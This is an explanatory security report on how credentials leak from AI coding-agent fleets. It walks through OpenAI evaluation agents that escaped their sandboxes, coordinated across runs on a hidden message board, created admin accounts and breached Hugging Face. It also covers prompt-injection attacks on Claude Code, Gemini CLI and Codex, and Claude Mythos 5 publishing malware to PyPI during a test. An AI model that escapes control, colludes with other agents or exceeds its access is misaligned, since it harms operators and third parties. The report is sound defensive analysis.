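OpenAI's responders disabled 311 Artifactory repositories that agents had used for messages and deleted 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created. OpenAI then removed Artifactory from its research sandboxes, blocked ExploitGym and moved all research sandboxes into small virtual machines that initially had no outgoing network access.

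In the longer term, OpenAI plans to permit only a short list of network destinations, use two independent layers of network controls, and isolate or replace services that sandboxes share. The plan does not include separate credentials for each run. OpenAI is also expanding its automated monitoring of agents' reasoning. If staff receive a severe alert and cannot establish within 30 minutes that it is false, they are expected to pause the activity. OpenAI says that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face, but this judgement was made in hindsight about a system designed after the attack.

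### Would separate credentials have stopped it?

Giving each run its own mirror credential would probably have prevented few of these steps by itself.

| Date | What the agents did | Would a separate credential for each run have prevented it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| May 12–13 | Left notes for other runs | Only if runs could not read what other runs had written |
| June 26 | Gained administrator access to the mirror | Probably not, if each run's credential had the same permissions |
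| July 8 | Built a new message board | No, the shared credential was already gone |
| July 10 | Posted Hugging Face user credentials | No, the credentials came from the public internet |
| July 13 | Stole the mirror's signing key | No, they used another flaw |
| July 19 | Used the signing key again | No, but replacing the key would have |

The message board depended on shared storage more than on a shared credential. Even if 1,000 runs each had their own credential, they could still leave notes for each other in a folder they could all write to. To prevent that, OpenAI would have had to give each run its own view of the mirror or stop requests from leaving anything that other runs could see.

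In *The Hugging Face Incident Is Not an AI Story*, security engineer Horatau (2026) similarly criticizes OpenAI for isolating its agents from one another but letting them all reach a shared component with network access. In July, the agents rebuilt their board and escaped again without the shared credential, which supports this view. Once one agent had posted a credential to the board, hundreds of agents across runs could use it.

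Separate credentials might have helped more with the response, because responders might have been more willing to act if they could have cut off individual runs. They would also have had to find and delete the administrator accounts from June 26, which no longer depended on any run's credential. A lack of tracing does not explain why the trouble continued, since responders already knew on June 27 which evaluation was causing it.

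Stopping the evaluation on June 27 would have ended more than a week of access to the mirror. It might not have prevented the July attack, which began in new runs and used a different flaw. But a fuller investigation could have revealed the message board's importance before OpenAI started those runs. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several such warnings that OpenAI missed or did not act on.

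The case is also extreme. OpenAI had turned off safeguards to measure what the models could do, and had trained the main model to be unusually persistent. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model has ever solved, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. In preliminary tests after the incident, OpenAI found that its production harness and instructions could make attempts to compromise infrastructure more than 100 times rarer. An ordinary coding fleet with a shared mirror credential is therefore much less likely to produce an attack like this, although a hostile package or an injected instruction could exploit the same shared access.

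The case for narrower credentials is stronger at Hugging Face than at OpenAI. If each cluster had required its own connector credential, the agents would have needed to steal another one to enter the second cluster. If the connector credential and the network key had been kept in separate objects with separate permissions, the agents might have had to find another way to get one of them. The server credentials that could read only one machine's details show that such limits can work even after a credential is stolen.

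## How do tool calls expose a credential?

OpenAI's agents searched for credentials, but a tool call can also expose one during ordinary work. For example, an agent might read a settings file or run a failing test whose output contains a key. The harness then sends that output to the model provider. An attacker who can get text into the agent's input can cause the same leak deliberately and try to have the key sent somewhere the attacker can read it.

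### One call, step by step

Suppose the bug-fixing agent is ready to open its pull request and needs the GitHub token. The model writes a shell command as the tool call's argument. The command can refer to the token by the name of the environment variable that holds it. The shell then fills in the value when the command runs, and the model never handles the token itself. But if the token is already in the conversation, the model may write it out in full, and the harness's record of the command will contain it too. According to iTnews' *"Don't ask again" in Anthropic's Claude Code leaks developer secrets*, Claude Code can save the command to disk, including the token, if the user tells it not to ask about that command again.

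The harness runs the command, which sends the token to GitHub. This is the only disclosure the operator wants. A mistaken or malicious argument could send the token to a different server, and whoever runs that server could use the token because it is a bearer credential.

Most commands that use a token don't include it in the output they return, but some do. For example, a command may display a settings file that contains the token, or a program in debugging mode may print each web request with its headers. The ClawHub study found that add-on skills can also print credentials by mistake.

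Finally, the harness adds the output to the model's context, the text it sends to the provider with each request. The provider is not an attacker and usually has a contract with the operator, but the operator can't check who reads the provider's copy. Once the token is in the context, the model can also repeat it anywhere it writes text, including a web request, a commit message or an instruction to another agent, whereas before only programs in the sandbox could use it.

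One of GitGuardian's scanners checks a developer's prompt for secrets before the model receives it, and checks each command or file read before the agent carries it out, according to Help Net Security's *Product showcase* (2026). It can block the action at either point. It also checks the output, but by then the tool has run, so it only notifies the developer. If a test suite prints a key when it fails, the blocking checks could therefore miss it.

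A proxy could block a credential in a tool's output before it enters the model's context. Anthropic says that proxies in Claude Code and Cowork can inspect output at this point, but it describes this as a defence against hidden instructions, not leaked keys.

### Leaks without an attacker

In November 2026, the network security company NordLayer reported that an AI coding assistant had leaked passwords while following instructions. According to TechRadar's *'I leaked secrets'*, a quality assurance engineer asked the assistant to review proposed software changes. The project's instructions directed it to a configuration file for an access token to GitLab, a code-hosting service. The file also held production passwords, a token for the human resources system and credentials for a business intelligence service. The assistant read the whole file in 10 sessions over three weeks, and each time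 the contents went to an outside AI service.

The assistant later opened a fresh copy of the project that lacked the file. It retrieved all the computer's environment variables instead, which exposed more passwords. It then said in the conversation that it had leaked secrets and recommended replacing them.

The task needed only the GitLab token. The other secrets leaked because somebody had stored them in the same file and the assistant read all of it. NordLayer sells the monitoring product that found the case, so it has an interest in publicising it, but the case is not unusual, since reading a settings file is one of the most common things a coding agent does.

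This happened on one engineer's computer. In a fleet, the same mistake would repeat, because project instructions are usually stored in the repository and every run that clones it gets them. If 1,000 runs examined changes to this project, nearly all of them might print the file. The earlier calculations used a 1 in 10,000 chance that a run leaks its key, but for these runs the chance would be close to 1. Giving each run its own GitLab token would not protect the other passwords, which would be the same in every copy of the file.

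NordLayer also described an employee who wanted an assistant to fetch pages from the company's internal documentation. The approved connection appeared to block this, so the employee asked whether a new API token would work, and the assistant confirmed that it did. The company's restrictions on the approved connection did not apply to the new token. An operator who limits an agent's credentials can lose that protection if users give the agent other credentials.

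### How often agents share data they don't need

*AgentLeak* (El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah, 2026) measured how often agents pass on private data that a task doesn't require. Its 1,000 tasks are split equally between healthcare, finance, law and corporate work. Each task typically comes with 29 private fields, of which the agents need about three. An agent that schedules a medical appointment, for example, needs the patient's name and preferred times but not the diagnosis. The benchmark counts a leak whenever a field that the task doesn't require appears in a channel, even if no outsider sees it.

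Half the tasks involve no attack, and the rest include attempts to manipulate the agents. Five models attempted each task twice, once as a single agent and once as a pair in which a coordinator delegates work to another agent. This produced 4,979 usable records, each covering both attempts. The benchmark can monitor seven channels, but the researchers tested only three at full scale. The table gives the rates for pairs of agents on those three channels.

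| Channel | What it carries | Amount of testing | How often it leaked |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Final output | The answer to the user | 4,979 records | 27.2% |
| Messages between agents | Delegated work and results | 4,979 records | 68.8% |
| Shared memory | Information that agents store for later | 4,979 records | 46.7% |
| Tool inputs | Arguments sent to outside services | 100 tasks per model | 62% to 86%, depending on the model |
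| Logs | Records of the agents' reasoning and actions | 100 tasks per model | More often than tool inputs |
| Tool outputs | Data that tools return | One run per model | One item in every run |
| Files | Documents and stored records | Demonstration only | No rate |

Single agents leaked private data in their final output 43.2% of the time, more often than pairs did. But pairs also send messages and share memory, and with those channels included, 68.9% of their attempts leaked something.

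An operator who checks only final answers would miss most of these leaks. In 41.7% of all records, or about 60% of those with any leak, the pair's messages or memory contained a leak but its final answer was clean. In the smaller test of tool inputs and logs, private data escaped through one of those channels in over 65% of tasks while the final answer stayed clean.

Attacks made little difference to the messages between agents, which leaked in 69.3% of records without an attack and 66.3% of those with the strongest attacks. This is good evidence that agents overshare even when nobody attacks them. It doesn't support the paper's claim elsewhere that attacks explain the high overall rate, which the paper bases on a smaller test without attacks that found rates of only 28% to 35%.

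These rates probably don't apply directly to credentials, because the private fields were personal and business data. The researchers sorted 226 leaks by type, and 82% were paraphrases, such as "the patient has diabetes" instead of the diagnostic code. A thief can't use a paraphrased API key. The researchers also planted unique marker strings, which resemble keys more closely, and found only 18 exact copies among the sorted leaks. Models may seldom repeat a random string that has nothing to do with the task.

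When a command displays a file, the tool output contains an exact copy of any key in that file. The NordLayer leak happened this way. AgentLeak tested tool outputs only in single runs of a demonstration program with deliberate flaws, so there is still no good measurement of leaks through tool outputs, the channel that matters most for credentials.

The tested models are also old by the standards of late 2026, and their leak rates varied widely. Messages between agents leaked in 28.1% of records with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 96.2% with Mistral Large. Newer models may leak less, but the benchmark can't show how much less.

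El Yagoubi and colleagues also tested defences. Telling agents to protect privacy reduced leaks in final answers from 48% to 19%, but leaks in messages and memory fell only from 31% to 29%. A filter on final answers nearly eliminated leaks there but had no effect on leaks in the other channels.

Removing unneeded fields from messages and memory worked much better. In a test on 120 tasks, it cut leaks in those channels from 31.5% to 2.4%, while the share of tasks completed fell from 78.6% to 73.9%. Some of that drop occurred because agents sometimes need to share private data to do their work, such as a patient's name when scheduling an appointment. Redacting credentials could reduce task completion less, since an agent can open a pull request without knowing the token's value.

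### Planted instructions

An attacker can use prompt injection to make an agent retrieve a secret. Elad Meged of Novee Security, a company that builds AI agents for security testing, demonstrated this on coding agents made by Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Novee published the findings in July 2026, and Meged gave further details at the Black Hat security conference in August.

All three companies used their agents to process submissions to their own public GitHub repositories. Anyone can submit a bug report or proposed change to such a repository, and the agent may read it before any person does. Meged tested the default configurations, so user misconfiguration does not explain the results.

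*Critical Flaws Found in Anthropic, Google, and OpenAI Coding Agents* (Underhill, 2026) reports that Meged could read files and steal credentials for GitHub and Anthropic's API in Anthropic's workflow. Google's workflow also exposed credentials, which an attacker might have used to tamper with software that other people download. Google's harness removed secrets from the environment it gave to each command, but a command could still read the environment of the process that started it, which is the Linux weakness described in the first section.

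OpenAI's workflow ran Codex in two stages that shared a workspace. An attacker could get the first stage to leave instructions in a file, and the second stage, which had more permissions, would follow them. Published accounts describe this as a way to control the second stage and don't identify any secret that Meged took from OpenAI.

Help Net Security's *An AI agent can pass every safety check and still leak secrets* explains how two reasonable decisions could combine to expose a secret. The harness approved a command because it looked safe, for instance because it only read data. The workflow then posted the command's output in the public discussion by default. Either step alone would do little harm, but together they let a stranger submit a bug report and find a secret in the reply.

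Meged argues that a harness should check again whenever another part of the system uses an output, because the earlier approval may not apply to the new use. For example, a command that was safe to run in private may be unsafe if its output becomes public.

The three companies responded differently:

- **Anthropic** fixed a series of flaws and paid a bounty for each round of findings. The first flaw had let Meged run code despite 23 security checks. Anthropic removed the agent's shell access, but Meged then extracted secrets through read commands that the harness approved automatically, and later through a website that it also approved automatically.
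- **Google** gave its flaw the maximum severity score of 10.0 and redesigned how Gemini CLI, its coding agent, decides what to trust when nobody is supervising it. Help Net Security's *Zero-click RCE vulnerability hit four major AI coding agents, two remain unpatched* (2026) reports that Google has since deprecated the agent altogether.
- **OpenAI** split its workflow into isolated jobs and warned in its documentation that the instruction file could contain untrusted text.

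*Researcher Finds Same Trust Flaw Across Claude Code, Gemini CLI, And Codex* (Witts, 2026) reports that the companies have patched all the flaws. However, SC Media's *AI coding tools vulnerable to malicious GitHub issues* reports that Novee found similar configurations in more than 100 other public repositories. OpenAI's change to its own workflow would not fix the workflows in those repositories. Meged thinks that paying for one bug at a time can make a problem look solved when the underlying design has not changed.

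A planted instruction can even expose a credential that never enters the model's context. Claude Code attaches the user's login token to each request it sends to Anthropic's model. Researchers at the security company Forever Security wrote an instruction file that asked the agent to change where those requests went. Help Net Security's *AI coding agents fall for malicious instructions planted in the Downloads folder* (2026) reports that Claude Code normally asks a person to approve such a change and often refuses suspicious ones, but followed through in about half of the tests. It then sent its requests, including the token, to the researchers' server, and the researchers used a captured token to take over the account. A scanner that checked only tool outputs would not have found the token, because it was in the harness's own requests.

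The chance that an injection works depends on where the instructions come from. Anthropic reports that in a prompt injection benchmark, about 0.1% of single attempts succeeded against its Claude Opus 4.7 model, rising to 5% or 6% when attackers could adapt over 100 attempts. But in an internal security exercise in February 2026, an Anthropic researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a prompt that mixed ordinary setup steps with an instruction to send the employee's Amazon cloud credentials to an outside address. When Anthropic repeated the prompt 25 times, Claude sent the credentials 24 times. Anthropic's model-level defences rely on what the user appears to want, and here the user had supplied the instructions.

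Even if an agent follows a piece of malicious text only 0.1% of the time, there is a 63% chance that at least one of 1,000 independent runs will follow it. Human approval is not a dependable safeguard either. Anthropic found that Claude Code users approved roughly 93% of permission requests, and a large fleet usually has nobody available to read them.

### What an egress allowlist can't stop

After the phishing exercise, Anthropic concluded that only limits on the agent's environment could reliably prevent such a theft. The operator could keep the credential file out of the agent's reach or use an egress allowlist to block the connection to the attacker's server. An allowlist would also have blocked the leak in Forever Security's test, where Claude Code sent its login token to an unapproved server. Allowlists are much less useful when the secret can leave through an approved service.

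An allowlist could not have prevented the NordLayer leak, because an agent that uses an outside model has to contact the model's provider. An agent that answers bug reports has to be able to post on GitHub, and if its answer contains a key, the allowlist lets the key through with the rest of the text. OpenAI's agents likewise left their messages on a package mirror that they were allowed to contact.

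An approved service can leak information even if the agent only downloads from it. Claude Code's web tool treated every address on Hugging Face as approved, including pages that an attacker controlled. Hugging Face publishes download counts, so an attacker could make the agent request files in a pattern and recover information from the counts. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-54316* (2026), a public record from Spain's cybersecurity institute, rates the flaw medium severity and lists version 2.1.163 as the end of the affected range. CERT.hr's *CVE-2026-54316*, the Croatian listing, adds that an attacker could extract files, environment variables and command output this way.

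This was a list of sites that the web tool could visit without approval, not a network block. But a network allowlist that included all of Hugging Face would have allowed the same requests. The agent did not have to post anything, so a download-only rule would not have stopped it either.

In the Cowork flaw described in the first section, a malicious file got Claude to upload a user's files to an attacker's Anthropic account. Anthropic had thought of its allowlist as a list of safe destinations. It now recommends treating each entry as permission to use every function at that destination, including file uploads.

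Anthropic fixed the flaw by adding a proxy inside Cowork's virtual machine. It forwards requests to Anthropic's API only if they carry the session token issued to that machine, so it rejects an attacker's key. Anthropic put the check there because its servers could not tell Cowork's requests from those of any other program. The proxy also blocks requests that would make the server fetch data from elsewhere.

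That check might not be enough if the attacker has stolen the victim's own credentials. Help Net Security's *Stolen Claude API keys can turn Claude Code into a remote-controlled implant* describes a lab test that the security company Darktrace published in November 2026. The researchers assumed that an attacker had already broken into a developer's computer and obtained the user's Claude credentials. On a simulated company network, they controlled Claude Code remotely and extracted a 1 GB file through Anthropic's API.

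The agent received nine jobs through a memory store, an Anthropic feature that lets agents keep notes between sessions. It carried out the jobs and wrote its results in the same store. It also found a working account on the simulated network, used it to download the file, and uploaded the file to Anthropic in three pieces. Every instruction and result passed through the address that Claude Code normally uses to contact its model, so an allowlist that let the agent work would also have let this traffic through.

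The test began with stolen credentials and a compromised machine, and the researchers had turned off the agent's permission requests, so it does not show that an outsider can do this to any Claude Code user. Darktrace found no vulnerability in Anthropic's platform and has not seen real attackers use the technique. The company, which sells products that detect unusual network activity, recommends looking for agents that exchange unusual amounts of data with their provider. It tested only Anthropic's platform, but its chief AI officer, Tim Bazalgette, says OpenAI has an equivalent file-upload service.

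A standard Anthropic API key could reach the memory stores, but an OAuth login could not. OAuth is a system for granting limited access without sharing a password or long-lived key. An operator who gives an agent an OAuth login instead of an API key can therefore remove the channel that Darktrace used for commands while still letting the agent contact its model.

Operators can make an allowlist safer by restricting what an agent may do at each destination, such as by permitting requests only to chosen repositories or uploads only to the company's own account. But the rules must still allow whatever the task requires. An agent that opens pull requests has to send text to GitHub, so a key in its context can end up in a pull request on a permitted repository.

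## How do package installs expose a credential?

A malicious package can steal a credential without deceiving the agent's model. To run a project's tests, the bug-fixing agent first installs the packages the project depends on, and some packages run their own code during installation. That code normally runs under the agent's user account, so it can read any credential the agent's shell can read. The install appears to succeed as usual, so the model gets no sign of the theft.

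### Code that runs before anyone uses the package

JavaScript packages mostly come from npm, a public registry whose installation tool has the same name. A package can include install hooks, which are scripts that the tool runs before, during or after installation. Many hooks have legitimate uses, such as compiling code for the machine they run on. Until July 2026, npm ran the hooks of every package it installed, including packages that only other packages needed and that the developer might never have heard of.

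Python packages mostly come from PyPI, a registry where attackers have often used `.pth` startup files instead. Python reads these files whenever it starts. They mainly list extra folders to search for code, but Python also executes any line in them that begins with `import`. *PEP 829* (Warsaw, 2026), which proposes changing this behaviour, describes it as a side effect of how the feature works. Python's *bpo-33944* (2019) added a warning to the official documentation that such a line runs at every startup, even if nothing uses the package.

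An install hook usually runs once, so by itself it can take only the credentials present at that moment. A Python startup file stays in the sandbox and runs every time Python starts, which may happen each time a coding agent runs a test, so it can also steal credentials that arrive later.

### What the attacks took

In the s1ngularity attack of August 2025, attackers put malicious code in npm packages and used coding agents already installed on victims' machines to look for secrets. A language model may recognise a password in an unfamiliar file that a search for fixed patterns would miss. This method worked on a laptop only if the owner had installed a coding agent, but sandboxes in a coding fleet often contain one.

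Shai-Hulud 2, a worm that spread in November 2025, used publishing tokens stolen from each victim to poison that victim's own packages, which then infected other people. GitGuardian counted 754 infected npm packages by November 26. It also counted 33,185 different secrets from the campaign, of which 3,760 still worked when it tested them. More had probably worked at the time of the theft, since many owners seem to have revoked or replaced theirs before the test. Some later articles wrongly attribute the 33,185 figure to the attack on LiteLLM, which happened about four months after GitGuardian published it.

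Most of the infected machines were build runners. Wiz's *Shai-Hulud 2.0 Aftermath* reports that only 23% of infections were on developers' machines, and that most of the runners were containers, as many agent sandboxes are.

The infected machines also seem to have held many of the same secrets. GitGuardian grouped the machines by how many secrets each held, and 44% held more than ten. Even if every machine held only the minimum for its group, the total would be over 125,000, nearly four times the number of unique secrets. If GitGuardian counted each secret once per machine, the average secret was on almost four machines. The malware may have caused some of this overlap, because it used GitHub tokens stolen from earlier victims to upload the files of victims who had none.

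LiteLLM is a Python library for calling many companies' models through one interface, so machines that install it tend to hold model API keys. In March 2026, attackers obtained a publishing token and published malicious versions of the library. LWN, a technical news site, reports that the second malicious version used a startup file. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) counts more than 119,000 downloads before PyPI quarantined the malicious releases. There were probably fewer victims than downloads, since one build system can download the same package many times.

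In October 2026, attackers poisoned Tensorlake's software development kit (SDK), an npm package that developers use to run AI agents and the code they write in sandboxes. Socket's *TensorLake npm SDK Compromised in ChainDrop Shai-Hulud Credential-Stealing Attack* (2026) identifies the malicious release as version 0.5.144. The law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Shai-Hulud Burrows Into The Software Supply Chain* (2026) explains that the sandboxes gave no protection because developers install the SDK outside them, on workstations, servers and build runners. Such a machine may hold the credentials for the whole fleet, so a theft there could do more damage than a theft from any one sandbox. The malware could also wipe the victim's home folder if somebody revoked a stolen GitHub token.

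In November 2026, attackers used the official PyPI account of Microsoft's agent-framework, a Python toolkit for building agents, to publish two malicious versions. Both also loaded the genuine code, so the framework worked normally. According to Help Net Security's *Credential stealer slipped into Microsoft's official Python agent framework*, the malware copied login files and read the environment variables of up to 300 other processes, so removing a secret from the agent's shell would not always have protected it.

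The stealer also requested new credentials (tokens) from Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, and the second version added requests to GitHub's build service. IT-Administrator's *Microsoft-Paket auf PyPI stiehlt Zugangsdaten* lists Azure's storage, its vault for secrets and its AI services among the targets. An operator who keeps every key out of a sandbox could still be exposed, because the cloud machine's own identity is enough to get a token. The security company StepSecurity cautions that the code only attempted these requests, and nobody has confirmed that any succeeded.

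PyPI quarantined the first malicious version after 31 minutes, according to TechRadar's *Microsoft's official Agent Framework Python package on PyPI hijacked to push login-stealing malware*. Two minutes later, the attackers uploaded a second version, which stayed up for about eight minutes. TechRadar estimates roughly 150 downloads, based on the package's usual 287 an hour. That rate gives about 187 for the combined 39 minutes, although some of those users would have installed an older, clean version.

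| Attack | When the malicious code ran | What it looked for | Time online | Known losses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shai-Hulud 2 | During an install or build | Environment variables, credential files, build secrets | Most infections came on one day | 33,185 secrets |
| LiteLLM | At every Python startup, in the second version | Credentials and other sensitive files | 2 hours 32 minutes | No count of secrets |
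| Tensorlake | Before installation, through a hook | npm and GitHub tokens, cryptocurrency wallets, AI tool settings | Detected after about 11 minutes | No count of secrets |
| agent-framework | At every Python startup | Cloud and build credentials, including new tokens | 39 minutes over two releases | None confirmed |

### A malware scanner among the victims

In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its model Claude Mythos 5 had published a malicious package that ran on 15 real systems. The model was taking a cybersecurity test in which it had to retrieve hidden information from a fictional company. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) says Claude was told in its prompt that it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open.

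Claude found setup instructions for the fictional company's developers that included installing a Python package that did not exist. It created a malicious package with that name and uploaded it to the real PyPI, expecting the company's systems to install it. PyPI's security systems automatically removed the package after about an hour.

One of the 15 systems was a security company's scanner that routinely installed new Python packages to check them for malware. Claude's code ran during the check and sent the company's credentials to a collection point that Claude had set up. Claude then used them to get into a company database.

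Anthropic initially said that Claude had treated the real systems as part of the exercise. Anthropic later concluded that the model had been reckless and that its reasoning was biased towards believing it was in a simulation, despite considerable evidence that it was not.

A scanner of this kind is a sandbox, since its purpose is to run code that may be hostile. This one also held credentials for other parts of the company's infrastructure. Anthropic believes that the scanner treated packages from PyPI as safe to install. Nobody had a reason to depend on such a new package, so many of the other 14 systems may have been automated too. Operators who use a scanner to protect an agent fleet should check what the scanner itself can read.

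### How many sandboxes a short attack reaches

Suppose that a fleet starts 10,000 sandboxes a day, spread evenly, and that each one installs the newest release of agent-framework when it starts. A day has 1,440 minutes, and the malicious versions were online for 39 of them:

10,000 × 39 / 1,440 ≈ 271

About 271 sandboxes would install the stealer, and any one of them would be enough to expose a shared key. Even a fleet that starts 37 sandboxes a day would have one affected, on average.

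The same fleet would start about 76 sandboxes in the 11 minutes before researchers detected the Tensorlake release, and about 1,056 while LiteLLM's malicious releases were online. Quick detection helps, but automated installs also start within minutes. Aikido's *Two malicious agent-framework releases hit PyPI in 33 minutes* warns that the damage is worst in pipelines and container builds that run a fresh install during the attack.

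A mirror that has already stored a copy of the release may keep supplying it after the registry removes the original, so the danger may last longer than the calculation assumes. During Shai-Hulud 2, an automated service that republishes certain npm packages in Maven, a registry for Java software, copied a poisoned package there. An operator with an internal mirror would have to delete the package from that mirror too. Sandboxes that had already installed the package would keep the startup file until somebody deleted the file or shut the sandboxes down.

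### What the defences miss

An egress allowlist would probably have stopped the agent-framework stealer from sending anything out, because the stealer used webhook.site, which few sandboxes need. But Shai-Hulud 2 uploaded its stolen files to GitHub, which most coding sandboxes have to reach. Operators therefore also need to keep malicious packages from running where they can steal credentials.

**Pinned versions.** An operator can pin packages by listing each one's exact version in a lock file. PyPI recommends that the file also include a hash, a fingerprint of each package's contents, so that the installer rejects a package that has changed. PyPI has also stopped publishers from adding files to older releases. *npm, PyPI, and Registry Changes You Should Actually Use in 2026* (Trent, 2026) recommends relying on this change alongside local settings.

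A sandbox pinned to agent-framework 1.26.0 would not have installed either malicious version. A lock file would have failed to protect users only if somebody created or updated it while a malicious version was available. IT-Administrator makes the broader claim that lock files would not have protected users, since the attackers published through the genuine account. Pinning leaves a risk at each update, but a fleet updates its pins far less often than it installs packages.

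Many users don't pin package versions. PyPI estimates from download figures that 40% to 50% of LiteLLM installs took the newest version. Coding agents can also bypass pinning. If an agent decides it needs a package that isn't in the lock file, an ordinary install command fetches the latest release. The agent may also be able to edit the lock file.

A new package version can be unsafe to pin even if its origin has been verified. In May 2026, attackers hijacked the release process of TanStack, a collection of JavaScript libraries, and published 84 malicious versions of 42 packages. The Hacker News' *Mini Shai-Hulud Worm Compromises TanStack, Mistral AI, Guardrails AI & More Packages* (2026) reports that the malicious versions carried valid signed records of their origin.

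Installers can enforce a waiting period by ignoring any release younger than a chosen age, such as three days. PyPI quarantined the malicious LiteLLM and agent-framework releases in under three hours, so even a one-day wait would have kept both out. The blogger Stéphane Robert notes that pnpm, an alternative to the npm tool, has enforced a 24-hour wait by default since April 2026. The npm tool has offered the option since February but leaves it off by default.

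Waiting also delays security fixes. PyPI advises users to scan for known vulnerabilities so they can install urgent fixes sooner. Two common update tools, Dependabot and Renovate, skip the wait for security updates by default.

A waiting period also works only if somebody else finds the malware before the wait ends. PyPI received 13 reports from users about LiteLLM, but users who are waiting can't report problems with a release they haven't installed. Scanners that install new releases immediately can make up for much of this lost reporting. But malware that stays inactive for a week, or runs only on certain machines, could go undetected during a three-day wait.

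Since version 12, released in July 2026 by its owner, GitHub, npm no longer runs the install hooks of a project's dependencies unless the project explicitly allows them (GitHub, *Upcoming breaking changes for npm v12*, 2026). It also refuses by default to install packages directly from Git repositories. GitHub had warned that such packages could run code during installation even with hooks disabled (*npm bulk trusted publishing config and script security now generally available*, 2026).

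The new default would have blocked the hook in the Tensorlake SDK. The attackers used a hook anyway, three months after npm 12 came out, probably because many machines still had older versions. Infosecurity Magazine's *GitHub to Update npm to Thwart Software Supply Chain Attacks* reports that security researcher Paul McCarty expects developers to approve blocked hooks without checking them, to get the build working. An agent told to fix a failing build could do the same, unless the operator prevents it from changing the list of approved hooks.

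Malware that runs when a program uses the package does not need an install hook. On July 8, 2026, the day npm 12 came out, attackers published a malicious version of a cryptocurrency library from Injective Labs. The Hacker News' *Injective Labs GitHub Compromise Pushes Wallet-Key-Stealing npm Packages* (2026) reports that it stole wallet keys when a program called the library's functions. SC Media's *MemTensor npm, PyPI packages compromised with cross-platform credential stealer* describes a similar attack in September on MemOS, a memory system for agents. The malicious npm version ran when the agent's gateway started and again when a user submitted a prompt. An agent usually installs a package in order to use it, so this kind of malware may run soon after the install.

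The npm setting does not affect Python. Under Warsaw's proposal, *PEP 829*, Python will stop executing code in `.pth` files after a three-year transition. Packages will still be able to run code at startup, but they will have to name the function in a separate file, which makes startup code easier to inspect. Python's Steering Council accepted the proposal and asked that it acknowledge that the overall threat from a malicious installed package has not changed.

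**Prebuilt images.** An operator can install packages once, save the result as an image and start every sandbox from it. Suppose the operator builds one image a day, at a random time, and uses it for the next 10,000 sandboxes. The chance that the build falls within the 39 minutes is 2.7%. If it does, all 10,000 sandboxes contain the stealer. The average is still 271 sandboxes per attack, but in 97% of attacks no sandbox contains it.

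Prebuilt images are a large improvement for a fleet with a shared key, because without them a package attack would almost certainly reach at least one sandbox and expose the key. If each sandbox has its own key, prebuilt images replace a moderate loss in every attack with a rare but very large one. The operator may also hear about the attack in time to discard the image before any sandbox uses it.

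Ready-made images from other people carry the same risk as packages. When attackers compromised elementary-data, a Python package, they also published a malicious image labelled "latest", according to StepSecurity's *elementary-data compromised on PyPI and GHCR*. An image also contains only the packages that the operator expected to need, so if the agent installs another one during its task, that install can still expose a credential.

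An operator can install packages before adding any credentials to the sandbox. This protects against an install hook that runs once and exits, because there is no credential for it to take. OpenAI's cloud version of Codex does the reverse, making secrets available only during setup.

Keeping credentials out of the sandbox during an install does not protect against malicious code that remains afterward. A startup file like the one in agent-framework would run again the next time the agent started Python, when the credentials would be there. The TanStack malware added itself to Claude Code's settings so that it would run at each launch, and left a program running to watch for GitHub tokens. Moving the installed packages to a fresh sandbox would leave the running program behind but could bring a startup file along.

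An installer needs a registry token to download private packages, and a project file in the repository can redirect that token to an attacker's server. The Hacker News' *npm 12 Disables Install Scripts by Default to Reduce Supply Chain Risk* (2026) describes a new pnpm setting that ties the token to one server and ignores project files that try to change it. A malicious hook that runs during the install could still read the token, so operators should use a token that only permits downloads.

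## How do logs and traces expose a credential?

Logs and traces can carry a credential out of a sandbox with no attacker involved. A log is a running record of what a program did. A trace links the records of one run so a developer can follow it from the first prompt to the last tool call. Operators need both because an agent's mistakes are hard to reconstruct afterwards. If a command prints a credential, the logging systems copy it along with everything else, often to storage that outlasts the sandbox.

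### One printed token

Suppose the bug-fixing agent runs a helper script with a leftover debugging line that prints the GitHub token to standard output, the stream that a terminal displays. The harness captures this output, saves it in its transcript of the conversation and includes it in the next prompt.

In many fleets, prompts pass through a model gateway, a server that forwards requests to model providers and tracks spending. If the gateway logs the body (the content) of each request, it stores another copy of the token every time the agent calls its model. If the script prints the token just before the 11th of 100 calls and the harness never condenses the conversation, the gateway's log will contain 90 copies.

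The tracing service also receives the script's output, as one step of the run. If the agent pushes its change and the project's build service runs the same script, the build log may show whatever token the build service holds. Backups then copy all of these records.

| Record | Who can usually read it | How long it usually lasts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Terminal output | Anyone with access to the sandbox, and any service that collects its output | Until the sandbox closes, or longer if a service collects it |
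| Harness transcript | Developers who debug the agent, and code in the sandbox if the file is there | Until somebody deletes the session |
| Trace | Everyone with access to the project's traces, and often an outside tracing company | As long as the tracing service's settings allow |
| Gateway request log | The gateway's administrators | Until a clean-up rule removes it, if the operator has set one |
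| Build log | Everyone who can read the repository, which may be the public | As long as the build service's settings allow |
| Backup | Infrastructure staff and the storage company | Until the backup expires, even if somebody has deleted the original |

These periods vary between operators, but a copy is dangerous only while the key still works. A backup that contains a one-hour token is harmless after an hour, even if the operator keeps it for a year. If a key works for three years, every record in the table is dangerous for as long as it exists.

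A credential can also reach the logs without any command printing it. In March 2026, LiteLLM, the library described in the previous section, disclosed that its gateway could record the headers of incoming requests, including API keys in plain text. This happened when a customer's own guardrail, a check that the gateway runs on each request, returned the whole request as its result, which the gateway logged. Administrators could see the keys in the spending logs, and anyone with access to the tracing system could see them there. The company lists the duration of the problem as unknown.

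Braintrust, which stores traces for AI developers, had a similar fault. Its add-on for LiteLLM copied model providers' credentials into trace metadata, the descriptive fields attached to each step. Customers can search old traces for the usual field names, but Braintrust warns that finding nothing does not rule out a leak, because developers can pass credentials under custom names.

Outsiders may also be able to get into the gateway itself. *Off Guard* (Cohen and Shriki, 2026) reports that Wiz scanned roughly 3,000 LiteLLM gateways on the public internet and found that nearly one in ten accepted a default master key or required no login. Wiz was looking for ways to take over the machines, but an intruder with a master key could probably also read the gateway's logs.

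### One store for the whole fleet

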